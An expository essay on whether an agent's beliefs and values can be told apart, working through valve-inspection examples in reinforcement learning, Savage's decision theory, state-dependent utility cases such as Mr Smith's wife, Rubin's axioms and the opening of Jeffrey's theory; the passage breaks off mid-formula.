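# Separating values from beliefs in reinforcement learning and Bayesian decision theory

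## Reward, belief and what it means to keep them apart

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, firm, animal or computer program, should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. Its choice depends on what it believes about the world and what it wants from the world. The standard theory assigns probabilities to the beliefs and utilities to the wants. Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn to choose well over many steps by trying actions and seeing what follows. It also works with beliefs and wants, but uses the term "reward" for what the agent wants.

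An agent's beliefs and goals can go wrong independently. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of a delivery drone. The same machine could carry a bomb instead of a pizza if it had a different goal. It could also have a perfectly friendly goal but set the pizza down in traffic because its map mislabels a highway as the delivery address. Someone repairing the drone would want to know whether to correct the goal or the map. This assumes that the drone has a separate goal and map, which can be found and changed one at a time. Theories of choice differ a good deal on whether an agent has to be like that.

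### Probability, utility and evidence

A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how confident the agent is that something is true. A utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants an outcome, with losses counting as negative. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's utility times its probability.

An agent is in charge of a valve that may be leaking. It assigns a leak a probability of 0.1 and a missed leak a utility of −100. Inspecting the valve always finds and fixes any leak, and has a utility of −5 whether or not there is one. Leaving the valve alone has an expected utility of 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 0 = −10, so the agent inspects.

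The classical justification for multiplying utilities by probabilities and adding the results is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which Levine states for lotteries, meaning probability distributions over a finite set of outcomes. Suppose the agent can compare any two lotteries, its preferences are never circular, small changes in probability never cause an abrupt reversal, and mixing two lotteries with the same third one in the same proportion never changes which of the two it prefers. Then there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries as the agent does. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale. The theorem takes the probabilities as given, so it shows how to infer the agent's values from its choices, but not how to infer its beliefs.

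An agent's prior is the probability it gives a hypothesis before seeing a piece of evidence, and its posterior is the probability it gives afterwards. Bayes' rule says how to update from one to the other, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by how likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how likely it is if the hypothesis is false. The agent above starts at odds of 1 to 9 on a leak. If a gauge gives a reading that is twice as likely with a leak as without one, the odds become 2 to 9, a probability of about 0.18.

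One more quantity will matter for the theories that write wants as probabilities. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and it is zero when they are the same. For distributions r and s over the same possibilities,

KL(r‖s) = Σ r(x) log [ r(x) / s(x) ]

Levine explains KL(r‖s) through surprise, defined as the negative logarithm of the probability an observer gave to what happened. KL(r‖s) is the average extra surprise of someone who believes s when the truth is r. The order of the two distributions matters. If half of all such valves leak, an observer who gives a leak a probability of 0.1 has an average extra surprise of 0.51 (in natural logarithms). If one valve in ten leaks and the observer gives a leak a probability of 0.5, the average extra surprise is 0.37.

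### The Markov decision process

Acting is hard largely because today's action changes tomorrow's options, which a single choice about a valve leaves out. The standard model for sequences of choices is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition probability P(s′|s, a) of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, a reward function R(s, a) that assigns a number to each pair of state and action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

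A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field's methods, points out that this is expected utility maximisation.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) uses an example small enough to check by hand. A maintenance manager sees whether a bus engine has low or high mileage and either keeps it or replaces it. Keeping a low-mileage engine earns 1 and, with probability 0.5, turns it into a high-mileage one. Keeping a high-mileage engine earns 0.2 and leaves it as it is. Replacing an engine costs 0.5 and always yields a low-mileage one. The discount factor is 0.9.

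Two functions summarise how good things are in such a problem. V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s first and following the policy after that. For the best policy, Q satisfies the Bellman equation,

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. V(s) is then simply the largest Q(s, a) available in s. In the engine problem the best policy keeps at low mileage and replaces at high mileage, and Rawat gives the values as 5.34 for a low-mileage engine and 4.31 for a high-mileage one. The second follows from the first: replacing costs 0.5 now and leads to a low-mileage engine one period later, and −0.5 + 0.9 × 5.34 is 4.31.

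The discount factor can be read as a preference or as a belief. Rawat writes that economists treat it as a feature of preferences, namely how willing the agent is to give up later rewards for earlier ones. In *Reinforcement Learning* it reflects an assumption that the interaction has a 1 − γ probability of ending at the next step. If γ is 0.9, the manager may be impatient, or may think there is a 10% chance each period that the depot closes. Every policy has the same value under both readings, so we cannot tell from the manager's replacement decisions which is right.

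### When the state is hidden

Unlike the manager, who can see the mileage, the agent with the valve cannot see the leak and has only the gauge to go by. A partially observed MDP, or POMDP, covers cases like the agent's by adding observations and a probability for each observation in each state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) applied techniques from operations research to choosing well in POMDPs.

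In a POMDP the agent has a belief state, which gives a probability for each state the world might be in, given everything the agent has observed and done. Levine describes the update in two steps. The agent first uses the transition probabilities to adjust its old belief for what may have changed since the last observation, and the result is the prior. It then applies Bayes' rule to the new observation. If the valve neither starts nor stops leaking between readings, the first step changes nothing and the second is the odds calculation above.

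No reward appears anywhere in that update. The belief about the valve would move in the same way if leaks were cheap, or welcome.

Treating the belief as the state turns the problem back into an ordinary MDP, as *A Comparative Tutorial of Bayesian Sequential Design and Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains. But *Reinforcement Learning* calls the exact calculation of the belief state and the best policy "wildly intractable", so practical systems approximate. Many use a recurrent neural network, whose internal activity summarises past observations without explicit probabilities. Such networks often do well, but they typically do not plan actions to gain information, because they contain no explicit measure of uncertainty.

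### Where reinforcement learning draws the line

An MDP specifies the transition probabilities and the reward function separately. Usually, the designer states the reward, and the agent learns by acting what its actions lead to. Rawat contrasts this with economics, where the analyst has to infer utility from the choices of people who already have it. Reinforcement learning commonly treats the reward calculation as part of the environment, wherever the hardware that computes it is located, because the calculation defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will.

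Texts do not always draw the line in the same place, though. In the general picture of an agent in *Reinforcement Learning*, the agent computes its own rewards by comparing its internal state with an internal goal. A few pages later, in the definition of the MDP, the environment sends the reward as a signal. Terms vary too. Rawat uses "model" for the transition probabilities and the reward function together, while Levine's "world model" contains only the probabilities, and utility is a separate ingredient. Levine's usage is safer for studying how beliefs and desires relate, because it does not build an answer into the definition.

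The designer may have stated the reward without the agent knowing it. Usually the agent starts out knowing neither the transitions nor the rewards. The simplest case is the bandit problem, named after the slot machine, in which each of several arms pays 1 or 0 with a fixed chance that the agent does not know. Suppose the agent begins by treating every possible chance as equally likely for some arm, so that it expects the arm to pay 0.5 on average. If it pulls the arm once and receives 1, Bayes' rule raises the expected payment to 2/3. This estimate of reward is a belief about what the arm will pay, and the evidence has changed it. The agent's preference for 1 over 0 has not changed. People who speak of an agent's reward function may mean either the estimate or the preference, and arguments about separating values from beliefs quickly go wrong when they confuse the two.

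### What a table of Q values keeps

The algorithm determines how far a trained agent keeps the designer's separation between reward and belief. A model-based learner estimates the transition probabilities and the reward function, stores both, and plans with them. A model-free learner does not estimate either. Q-learning, a standard model-free method, keeps only a table of Q values. After each step, it moves one entry a little way towards a target, which is the reward just received plus γ times the highest Q value in the new state.

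In the engine example, the reward and the wear probability both affect the table's entries, but the table stores neither number. Suppose the table is already correct and the manager keeps a low-mileage engine. Half the time the engine stays at low mileage, and the target is 1 + 0.9 × 5.34 = 5.81. Half the time it wears, and the target is 1 + 0.9 × 4.31 = 4.88. The entry hovers around their average, 5.34. The wear probability of 0.5 affects the entry by determining how often each target occurs, and the reward of 1 is part of both targets.

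Now change the problem in two different ways. In one version a replacement costs 1 instead of 0.5, which is a change in the reward. In the other a low-mileage engine wears with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5, which is a change in the world. The correct Q values, worked out from the Bellman equation, are these:

| Mileage and action | Original problem | Replacement costs 1 | Wear probability 0.8 |
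|---|---|---|---|
| Low, keep | 5.34 | 3.79 | 3.72 |
| Low, replace | 4.31 | 2.41 | 2.85 |
| High, keep | 4.08 | 2.37 | 2.76 |
| High, replace | 4.31 | 2.41 | 2.85 |

Either change moves all four entries. A model-based learner that is told about the change edits one number and plans again. A Q-learner has no such number, so it must act under the new conditions until every entry has reached its new value. An observer who saw only the top entry fall from 5.34 to about 3.75 could not tell whether engines had become more expensive or less durable. The other entries help in this case because the observer knows the rest of the problem. Without that knowledge, different dynamics and rewards can produce the same table.

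Some methods retain even less. REINFORCE adjusts a policy directly and learns only the probabilities of its actions in each state. Reinforcement learning therefore separates reward from belief when it defines the problem, but an agent can solve the problem without keeping them separate.

### Three senses of separation

"Keeping belief and want apart" can therefore mean more than one thing, and it is easy to show that they are separate in one sense and then claim they are separate in another.

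An agent has separation in storage if it contains one object for what it expects and another for what it wants, so that an engineer could read or replace either without changing the other. The model-based manager has this separation, unlike the Q-learner.

An agent's beliefs and utilities are separate in choice if an outside observer could work out both from the agent's choices over some range of situations, apart from the arbitrary zero and unit of utility. The technical term is identification. Rawat defines a quantity as not identified when two different values of it would produce the same distribution of observable data, in which case collecting more of that data can't distinguish them.

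Separation under evidence means that new evidence changes an agent's beliefs, by Bayes' rule, but not what it wants for its own sake. For example, a reassuring gauge reading lowers the probability of a leak but doesn't change how bad it would be to miss one.

An agent can have any one of these without the others. Two agents may each store a world model and a reward function in separate files and act alike, even though the contents of those files differ between the agents. Levine notes that the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a model with a goal. Another agent might consist only of a list of situations and the action to take in each. If the list matched the choices of an expected-utility maximiser, an observer who saw enough of those choices might recover a single probability and a single utility, although the agent stores neither. The bandit player can keep its reward estimates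 in a separate file, but they still respond to evidence.

### Two agents and a valve

Agent 1, the agent with the valve, puts the probability of a leak at 0.1 and the loss from a missed leak at 100. Agent 2 has an identical valve but puts the probability at 0.5 and the loss at 20. Inspecting the valve is a loss of 5 for both. Agent 1 expects to lose 0.1 × 100 = 10 by leaving the valve alone, and agent 2 expects to lose 0.5 × 20 = 10, so both inspect. They would also make the same choice if the loss from inspecting were any other amount, as long as it was the same for both. Their Q values are the same too, −5 for inspecting and −10 for leaving the valve alone.

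Then the gauge gives a reading that is 0.4 times as likely with a leak as without one. It is mild good news.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of a leak | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Loss from a missed leak | 100 | 20 |
| Expected loss before the reading | 10 | 10 |
| Odds of a leak after the reading | 0.4 to 9 | 0.4 to 1 |
| Posterior probability of a leak | 0.043 | 0.286 |
| Expected loss after the reading | 4.26 | 5.71 |
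| Choice after the reading | leave it alone | inspect |

Agent 1 stops inspecting, while agent 2 continues. The two agents would have made the same choice as each other at any price of inspection, but they respond differently to the same evidence because it changes their probabilities and not their losses. A learner that had stored only the values −5 and −10 could not have made this step, because no arithmetic on those two numbers gives 4.26 for one agent and 5.71 for the other. It would need separate table entries for each gauge reading, and experience of what tends to follow each one.

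The observer has learned less than it might seem. One reason is that the observer assumed both agents interpret the gauge in the same way. If agent 1 trusted the gauge a little less and took the reading to be half as likely with a leak as without one, its expected loss would be 5.26, and it would keep inspecting, just as agent 2 does.

Varying the evidence alone also fails to separate an agent's beliefs from its values. Agent 1 stops inspecting whenever a reading is less than about 0.47 times as likely with a leak as without one. A third agent, with a leak probability of 0.5, like agent 2, and a loss of 15.56, switches at the same point. As long as an inspection costs 5, agents 1 and 3 will act the same way on every gauge reading, even though agent 3 thinks a leak is five times as likely as agent 1 does.

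An observer can tell agents 1 and 3 apart by the highest price each will pay for an inspection. Before any reading, agent 1 will pay up to 10 and agent 3 only up to 7.78. This maximum price gives the product of an agent's probability and its loss, and the reading at which the agent switches gives a second equation in the same two unknowns. For agent 1, the only solution is a probability of 0.1 and a loss of 100. The observer needs to see choices under different stakes and different evidence, and must also assume that paying 5 hurts the agent equally whether or not the valve leaks. If utility is state-dependent, meaning that the value of the same prize or cost varies with the state of the world, these choices no longer determine the probability and the loss separately.

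## How Savage derives probability and utility from choices

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the American statistician Leonard Savage set out to derive both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its choices. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had taken the probabilities as given, but Savage started with only a ranking of options. His theorem became the leading argument that an outside observer can separate what an agent believes from what it wants. The argument depends on the assumption, also needed in the valve example, that a prize or a loss matters equally to the agent whichever state it is in.

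### States, consequences and acts

In Savage's theory, a state is a full description of whatever the agent is unsure about, and an event is a set of states. A consequence is anything that can happen to the agent that it cares about. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state. In the valve example, the two events of interest are that the valve leaks and that it is sound, and the consequences are a flood, the price of an inspection, and nothing. Leaving the valve alone is the act that leads to a flood if the valve leaks and to nothing if it is sound.

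A constant act has the same consequence in every state. Inspecting is one, because the agent pays the same price whether or not the valve is sound. Savage needs constant acts to define preferences between consequences. Preferring x to y means preferring to get x in every state over getting y in every state. He also requires the agent to rank every possible function from states to consequences, including some that nobody could offer, such as the constant act that brings a flood even if the valve is sound.

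### The seven postulates

Karni and Schmeidler (1991) briefly explain each of Savage's seven postulates in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*. Under P1, the agent can compare any two acts and its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers f to g and g to h, it prefers f to h. P2 is the sure-thing principle. For example, if two maintenance contracts pay the same amount when a valve is sound, the agent's choice between them depends only on what they pay when it leaks.

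P3 and P4 matter most for separating belief from value. P3 refers to null events. An event is null for an agent if the agent is indifferent between any two acts that differ only on that event.

**P3.** Let x and y be consequences, E a non-null event, and h any act. The agent prefers x in every state to y in every state if and only if it prefers "x on E, and h elsewhere" to "y on E, and h elsewhere".

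**P4.** Let x, y, x′ and y′ be consequences such that the agent prefers x to y and x′ to y′, and let F and G be any events. The agent prefers "x on F, and y elsewhere" to "x on G, and y elsewhere" if and only if it prefers "x′ on F, and y′ elsewhere" to "x′ on G, and y′ elsewhere".

Under P3, the agent ranks consequences the same way in every state. Karni and Schmeidler's example of a violation is someone out for a stroll who prefers to carry an umbrella if it rains and not to carry one if the sun shines. Under P4, an agent that would rather bet on F than on G for one prize would also rather bet on F for any other prize.

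The remaining postulates are more technical. P5 excludes an agent that is indifferent between everything. P6 requires that, for any strict preference between two acts, it is possible to divide the states into events so small that changing one act's consequence on any one of them does not reverse the preference. This condition can hold only if there are infinitely many states. P7 extends the theory to acts with infinitely many consequences.

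### Reading a probability off a bet

Savage defines "F is more likely than G" as a preference for winning a prize if F occurs over winning the same prize if G occurs. Under P4, it does not matter which prize the observer uses.

The observer turns this ordering into a number by comparing the event with other events that the agent finds equally likely to one another. Suppose agent 1 is indifferent between bets on any of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten coin tosses. It would rather win a prize if the valve leaks than win it on any 102 of the sequences, but it would rather bet on 103 of them than on the leak. Its probability of a leak is then between 102/1,024 and 103/1,024, or between 0.0996 and 0.1006. More tosses narrow this range, and P6 guarantees that fine enough divisions exist.

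Once the observer has the probabilities, they can treat every act as a lottery and find the agent's utilities by von Neumann and Morgenstern's method. The observer assigns utility 0 to a flood and 1 to no loss. If the agent is indifferent between paying for an inspection and a bet with a 0.95 probability of no loss and a 0.05 probability of a flood, the inspection has utility 0.95. Multiplying these utilities by 100 and subtracting 100 gives the scale agent 1 has used so far, on which a flood is −100, an inspection is −5 and no loss is 0.

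Savage's theorem states that an agent whose preferences satisfy P1 to P7 ranks acts by expected utility. There is a probability p and a utility u such that the agent weakly prefers f to g exactly when

Σ p(s) u(f(s)) ≥ Σ p(s) u(g(s))

With infinitely many states, the sums become integrals. Later versions of the theorem allow a finite number of states, which makes examples simpler. The theorem also establishes that the probability is unique and that the utility is unique except for its zero and unit. On the usual reading of Savage, enough choices would therefore determine exactly what an agent believes. Richard Jeffrey's later theory has a weaker uniqueness result.

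### The compensating change

That reading is mistaken, and a little algebra shows why. Choose any positive number a(s) for each state. Multiply each state's probability by a(s), and divide the results by their total so that they again add up to 1. Then divide all the utilities in that state by a(s):

q(s) = p(s) a(s) / N and w(x, s) = u(x) / a(s), where N = Σ p(s) a(s)

For any act f, a(s) cancels in every term, so

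Σ q(s) w(f(s), s) = (1/N) Σ p(s) u(f(s))

The expected utility of every act is multiplied by the same positive factor, 1/N, so the agent's ranking of acts stays the same. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, gives this formula and notes that the economist Edi Karni has often used it to show how arbitrary the split between probability and utility is.

In the valve example, if a is 5 for a leak and 5/9 for a sound valve, then N = 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 5/9 = 1. This change turns agent 1 into a version of agent 2 with a new attitude to inspections.

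| | Agent 1 | Agent 2, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a leak | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Loss from a missed leak | 100 | 20 |
| Loss from inspecting a leaking valve | 5 | 1 |
| Loss from inspecting a sound valve | 5 | 9 |
| Expected loss from leaving it alone | 10 | 10 |
| Expected loss from inspecting | 5 | 5 |

The adjusted agent 2 might be an engineer who hardly minds opening up a valve when there is something to fix but hates doing it for nothing. This engineer and agent 1 would make the same choice in every bet on the valve.

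New evidence does not help either, provided that both agents agree on how likely each gauge reading is in each state. Write l(e|s) for the probability of reading e in state s. Bayes' rule gives q(s|e) = q(s) l(e|s) / q(e), where q(e) is the overall probability of the reading for the agent with prior q, and p(s|e) has the same form. Putting these into the expected utilities gives

Σ q(s|e) w(f(s), s) = K Σ p(s|e) u(f(s)), where K = p(e) / (N q(e))

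K depends on the reading but not on the act, so the two agents still rank all acts alike. Karni and Schmeidler state this result, that different priors lead to different posteriors but the same preferences, and refer to their earlier work with Karl Vind.

When the gauge gave a reading 0.4 times as likely with a leak as without one, agent 1 stopped inspecting and the original agent 2 carried on. The adjusted agent 2 stops too. It now expects to lose 5.71 by leaving the valve alone and 6.71 by inspecting, both 1.34 times agent 1's figures of 4.26 and 5. The two agents make the same choice after every possible reading, because both switch when a reading is 9/19, or about 0.47, times as likely with a leak as without one. The original agents responded differently to evidence because of the assumption that inspecting loses 5 in both states.

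An observer can learn how an agent interprets the gauge by comparing its choices before and after a reading. For both agents, this reading multiplies the weight of what happens if the valve leaks, relative to what happens if it is sound, by 0.4. The observer could measure that factor if the agent's utilities stay the same, but couldn't infer the agent's prior from it, because the factor is the same for a prior of 0.1 as for a prior of 0.5.

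### What the postulates leave open

The theorem is correct. If utility is the same in every state, only one probability fits the agent's choices. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* locates the gap in the implicit assumption that a constant act also has constant utility, which the postulates do not imply. P3 keeps a state from reversing the agent's order of preference, and P4 keeps it from changing the agent's attitude to risk, but both allow a state to make everything matter five times as much, or a fifth as much.

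So the observer can assign almost any beliefs to the agent. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, points out that any probability that gives every state more than zero fits the agent's choices, as long as the observer adjusts the utilities to compensate. An observer could describe all agents who satisfy Savage's postulates as sharing one prior, such as equal probabilities for all states, however differently they behave.

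Choices reveal more about utility than about probability. Within one state, the compensating change preserves the order of consequences, the relative sizes of the gaps between them, and the agent's aversion to risk. An observer can therefore infer from agent 1's choices that a missed leak is twenty times as bad as inspecting a leaking valve, and the ratio is the same for the adjusted agent 2. The observer still cannot infer how bad an inspection is with a leak compared with an inspection without one, and cannot determine the probabilities without that comparison.

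### Mr Smith's wife

The game theorist Robert Aumann raised this difficulty in a letter to Savage dated 8 January 1971, which Drèze printed in a 1987 book (Aumann, 1987). Baccelli traces the case of Mr Smith to this correspondence. Mr Smith's wife is about to have an operation that will either cure her or kill her. In Baccelli's telling, Mr Smith is a surgeon who knows the procedure, and his wife would like to know what he thinks of her chances. A decision theorist offers him bets on the outcome, with prizes from 0 to 100 dollars.

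If she lives, the utility of x dollars for him is x. Baccelli works through four ways in which her death might change that.

| Mr Smith after her death | Utility of x dollars if she dies | His probability that she dies | Postulate that fails | What Savage's method finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | √x | 1/2 | P4 | No consistent order of likelihood |
| Ascetic | −x | 1/3 | P3 | Her death ranks below an impossible event |
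| Devastated | The same for every x | 1/2 | None | A probability of 0 |
| Downhearted | x/2 | 1/2 | None | A probability of 1/3 |

The cautious husband becomes risk-averse if his wife dies. He can bet on her death, which has a probability of 0.5, or on an event that has a probability of 0.1 and can happen only if she lives. For a prize of 100 dollars, the bet on her death has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the bet on the other event has 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he prefers to bet on the other event. For a prize of 9 dollars, the expected utilities are 1.5 and 0.9, so he prefers to bet on her death. His beliefs are definite, but which event his bets suggest he thinks more likely depends on the prize. Baccelli concludes that P4 is needed for the measuring method to work but is not a requirement of rationality, since it is not irrational for a widower to become more careful.

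If his wife died, the ascetic husband would renounce the world, and money would be a burden to him. Overall, he prefers a dollar to nothing, because its expected utility is 2/3 − 1/3, which is positive. But a dollar he receives only if she dies has an expected utility of −1/3, while a dollar bet on an impossible event has an expected utility of 0. By Savage's definition, he therefore considers the impossible event more likely than her death.

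Those two husbands at least reveal the problem by breaking a postulate, but the devastated husband breaks none. Nothing would matter to him after her death, so he does not care what a bet pays in that event, and he bets as an agent certain of her survival would. We therefore cannot safely infer even a probability of zero from his bets. The downhearted husband would still enjoy money after her death, but half as much. He thinks her chances are even, so each dollar counts for 1/2 × 1 if she lives and 1/2 × 1/2 if she dies. Savage's method assumes that money is worth the same to him whether she lives or dies, so it attributes the two-to-one ratio entirely to belief. Mrs Smith would wrongly conclude that her husband gives her a two-in-three chance of surviving.

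### Dollars and yen

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane showed in 1990 that the problem can also arise without grief, from the choice of a currency. Baccelli (2019) adapts their example in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*. Suppose there are three possible states, and a dollar buys 100 yen in the first, 125 in the second and 150 in the third. An agent is indifferent between three bets, each of which pays one dollar in a different state and nothing in the other two. If a dollar has the same value in every state, the agent must give each state a probability of 1/3.

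Now suppose one bet pays 100 yen in the first state, another pays 125 yen in the second, and another pays 150 yen in the third. Each payoff is worth exactly one dollar in its state, so the agent is again indifferent between the bets. But if a yen has the same value in every state, 100 times the first probability must equal 125 times the second and 150 times the third, which makes the probabilities 0.4054, 0.3243 and 0.2703.

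Both sets of numbers fit all of the agent's choices. The exchange rate between the dollar and the yen varies with the state, so they cannot both have constant value, and the agent's choices do not show which one does, if either. An observer who always kept accounts in dollars would never notice that they had to choose which currency to treat as constant in value.

Karni and Schmeidler propose accepting a convention that fixes the utility of a small gain from the agent's present wealth at the same level in every state. They call the resulting probabilities "subjective". These are useful in economics. For example, a risk-averse investor will put some money into a risky asset exactly when its expected return under these probabilities exceeds that of a safe one. But Karni and Schmeidler say that the probabilities need not represent what the investor believes, and they can change when the investor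 becomes richer. For the downhearted husband, the convention again gives 2/3 and 1/3.

### Rubin's axioms without a separation

The statistician Herman Rubin asked in 1987 how much of the standard theory would still hold under weaker axioms. *Rationality in Rubin's Sense* (Wechsler, 1991) sets out these axioms. Rubin begins with a function that gives the agent's choices from each set of available actions, and he allows the agent to randomise between actions.

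Rubin's first axiom is that the agent chooses something from every set of one, two or three actions. The second is a consistency condition that removing options the agent did not choose leaves its choices unchanged. He calls the third "nature isn't against you". If chance decides which of several problems the agent will face, the agent should choose in each problem as if it were the only one. Two more axioms deal with infinite sets and continuity. Together these five give a utility function for each state taken by itself. A sixth axiom, equivalent to the sure-thing principle, combines these functions into an overall utility, which is their weighted sum.

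Each weight is a probability multiplied by the scale of utility in that state, so the weights need not be probabilities themselves. The axioms provide no way to separate the two factors. Rubin noted that combining one agent's utilities across states is formally like combining several people's utilities into one, and there is no general way to compare different people's scales. He also held that an agent can be a coherent Bayesian without separating probability from utility, and Wechsler notes that one could add axioms that would separate them.

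The valve example illustrates Rubin's point. Multiplying each of agent 1's losses by the probability of its state gives 0.1 × 100 = 10 for a missed leak, 0.5 for inspecting a leaking valve and 4.5 for inspecting a sound one. The adjusted agent 2 has the same three products. An agent could store only these products and still respond properly to the gauge. When the reading of 0.4 arrives, it multiplies the two products that involve a leak by 0.4. Leaving the valve alone then comes to 4 and inspecting it to 0.2 + 4.5 = 4.7, so the agent leaves it alone. The agent can do this without containing a probability or a utility, but it needs the products for each state, because the totals of 10 and 5 are not enough.

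Some decision theorists would stop there, because the products are enough to predict what the agent will do. But Mrs Smith wants her husband's medical opinion, and a prediction of his bets is little use to her.

### Can the difficulty be repaired?

Savage replied to Aumann that the case describes the consequences in too little detail. Mr Smith either receives 50 dollars and has lost his wife, or receives 50 dollars and still has her, and these are different consequences that may well have different utilities. Once each consequence is described this fully, its value no longer seems able to vary with the state.

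Baccelli objects that the theory requires the agent to rank all functions from states to consequences, which now include the constant act of receiving "50 dollars, and the operation has succeeded" even in states where the operation has failed. Baccelli also objects that the redescription rules out every case of state-dependent utility in advance, including ordinary ones such as the value of money to someone who has fallen ill, which insurance economists study without difficulty. The redescription also doesn't prevent the compensating change, which works for any list of consequences, however detailed. The observer still has to assume that the fuller consequences have the same utility in every state, including states where they could not occur.

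Drèze looked for the missing information in the choices of agents who can influence the states they bet on. In 2004, he and Aldo Rustichini claimed that an observer can separate probabilities from state-dependent utilities only to the extent that the agent can influence the states. To see why influence might help, suppose that agent 1 can tighten the valve, which lowers the probability of a leak from 0.1 to 0.05. To keep matching agent 1's choices at all stakes, the adjusted agent 2 would need weights of 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 for a leak and 0.95 × 5/9 = 0.53 for a sound valve. These add up to only 0.78, so they can't be probabilities. Whatever the adjusted agent 2 thinks tightening does, the two agents will choose differently at some stakes about whether to tighten.

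However, the match would be perfect again if tightening the valve also shrank all the adjusted agent 2's utilities by a factor of 0.78. Baccelli's *Expected Utility in 3D* treats this as a second kind of freedom in Savage's theory, in which probabilities and utilities both vary with the act and the two variations cancel. To rule it out, the observer must assume something about how much the agent minds the actions themselves.

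Influence can also make beliefs harder to infer. In Drèze's example, an archer who is offered a bet that pays 100 dollars if he misses may take it because he intends to miss, whatever he thinks of his aim. Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, studies the case where the observer sees the bets but not the actions behind them, and concludes that influence is not enough in general to identify the agent's beliefs. The proposal does not help with Mr Smith, because he has no influence over the operation.

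In a theorem that Baccelli discusses at length, Karni and Schmeidler instead add questions about hypothetical lotteries to the agent's ordinary choices. Mr Smith might have to compare two lotteries, one of which gives a 30% chance of "50 dollars, and the operation has succeeded" and a 70% chance of "20 dollars, and the operation has failed". Each lottery fixes the probability that the operation succeeds, so his own opinion of her chances doesn't affect his answers, and they reveal his utilities in both states on a single scale. His answers must rank outcomes within each state the same way his ordinary choices do. His ordinary bets reveal products of probability and utility, and the observer divides these products by the utilities to get his probabilities.

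The same procedure would distinguish the two valve agents. Agent 1 would answer that paying for an inspection is equally bad with and without a leak, while the adjusted agent 2 would answer that it is nine times as bad without one. For both agents, probability times disutility for the inspection is 0.5 with a leak and 4.5 without one. Dividing these products by agent 1's disutilities of 5 and 5 gives its probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. Dividing them by the adjusted agent 2's disutilities of 1 and 9 gives 0.5 and 0.5. The method also recovers the beliefs of the cautious, ascetic and downhearted husbands. It shows that the devastated husband's indifference comes from his values, but it still can't give a number for his belief.

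The drawback is that nobody can act on such a preference. To choose between "100 dollars, and the operation has succeeded" and "nothing, and the operation has failed", Mr Smith would have to choose whether his wife lives. He can say which he prefers, but no bet on the operation can reveal it.

Baccelli argued in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* that if the agent has no influence over the events, any complete solution must use preferences that go beyond choices. For agents who maximise expected utility and satisfy all of Savage's postulates, the compensating change proves him right, because two agents with different beliefs make all the same choices. The argument is weaker for agents who break P3 or P4. Baccelli describes an agent whose utility for x dollars is x, −x, √x or −√x, depending on which of four events occurs. He says he knows of no extension of Savage's theorem that would find this agent's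 probabilities, but theorists might one day prove one.

He has since narrowed the claim. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* argues that the problem is less severe in some theories of choice other than expected utility, so that under certain assumptions choices can reveal beliefs even without influence. Theories of reinforcement learning agents mostly use expected utility, where the problem is most severe.

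### What a reward function adds

A designer who writes down a reward function supplies the comparison between states that Savage had to assume. In the engine example, the rewards for keeping and replacing an engine are on the same scale at every mileage. The Bellman equation adds rewards earned in different states, which makes sense only if a unit of reward is worth the same in each.

The designer does not have to make the value of a prize the same in every state for this to work. A reward function can assign −1 to inspecting a leaking valve and −9 to inspecting a sound one. The two numbers only have to be on a common scale, so that nobody needs to infer from behaviour how they compare. Someone who sees only what a person or an AI system does has no such scale.

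Suppose an observer learns that an agent skips inspecting a valve when a reading is less than 9/19 times as likely with a leak as without one, and that the agent maximises expected reward. If its reward is −100 for a missed leak and −5 for any inspection, its prior odds on a leak must be 1 to 9, a probability of 0.1. If its reward is instead −20 for a missed leak, −1 for inspecting a leaking valve and −9 for inspecting a sound one, the same behaviour implies even prior odds, a probability of 0.5.

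## How probability and value trade off in Jeffrey's theory

Savage's theorem yields a unique probability only if a constant act is equally good in every state. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey dispensed with constant acts and with the division into states and consequences. The agent has to imagine less in his theory than in Savage's, but its preferences also reveal less about its beliefs.

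### Ranking propositions

A proposition is anything that can be true or false, such as "the valve leaks" or "I inspect the valve". In Jeffrey's theory, an agent gives each proposition a probability P and a desirability V, which measures how much the agent would welcome the news that it is true. An act is a proposition that the agent can make true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* points out that the agent therefore assesses its own options somewhat as a third person would, assigning probabilities to its own acts as well as to events such as the weather. The philosopher Isaac Levi objected that probabilities for one's own acts make no sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz have replied that they are meaningful and that deliberation often needs them.

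If A and B cannot both be true, the desirability of "A or B" is an average:

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

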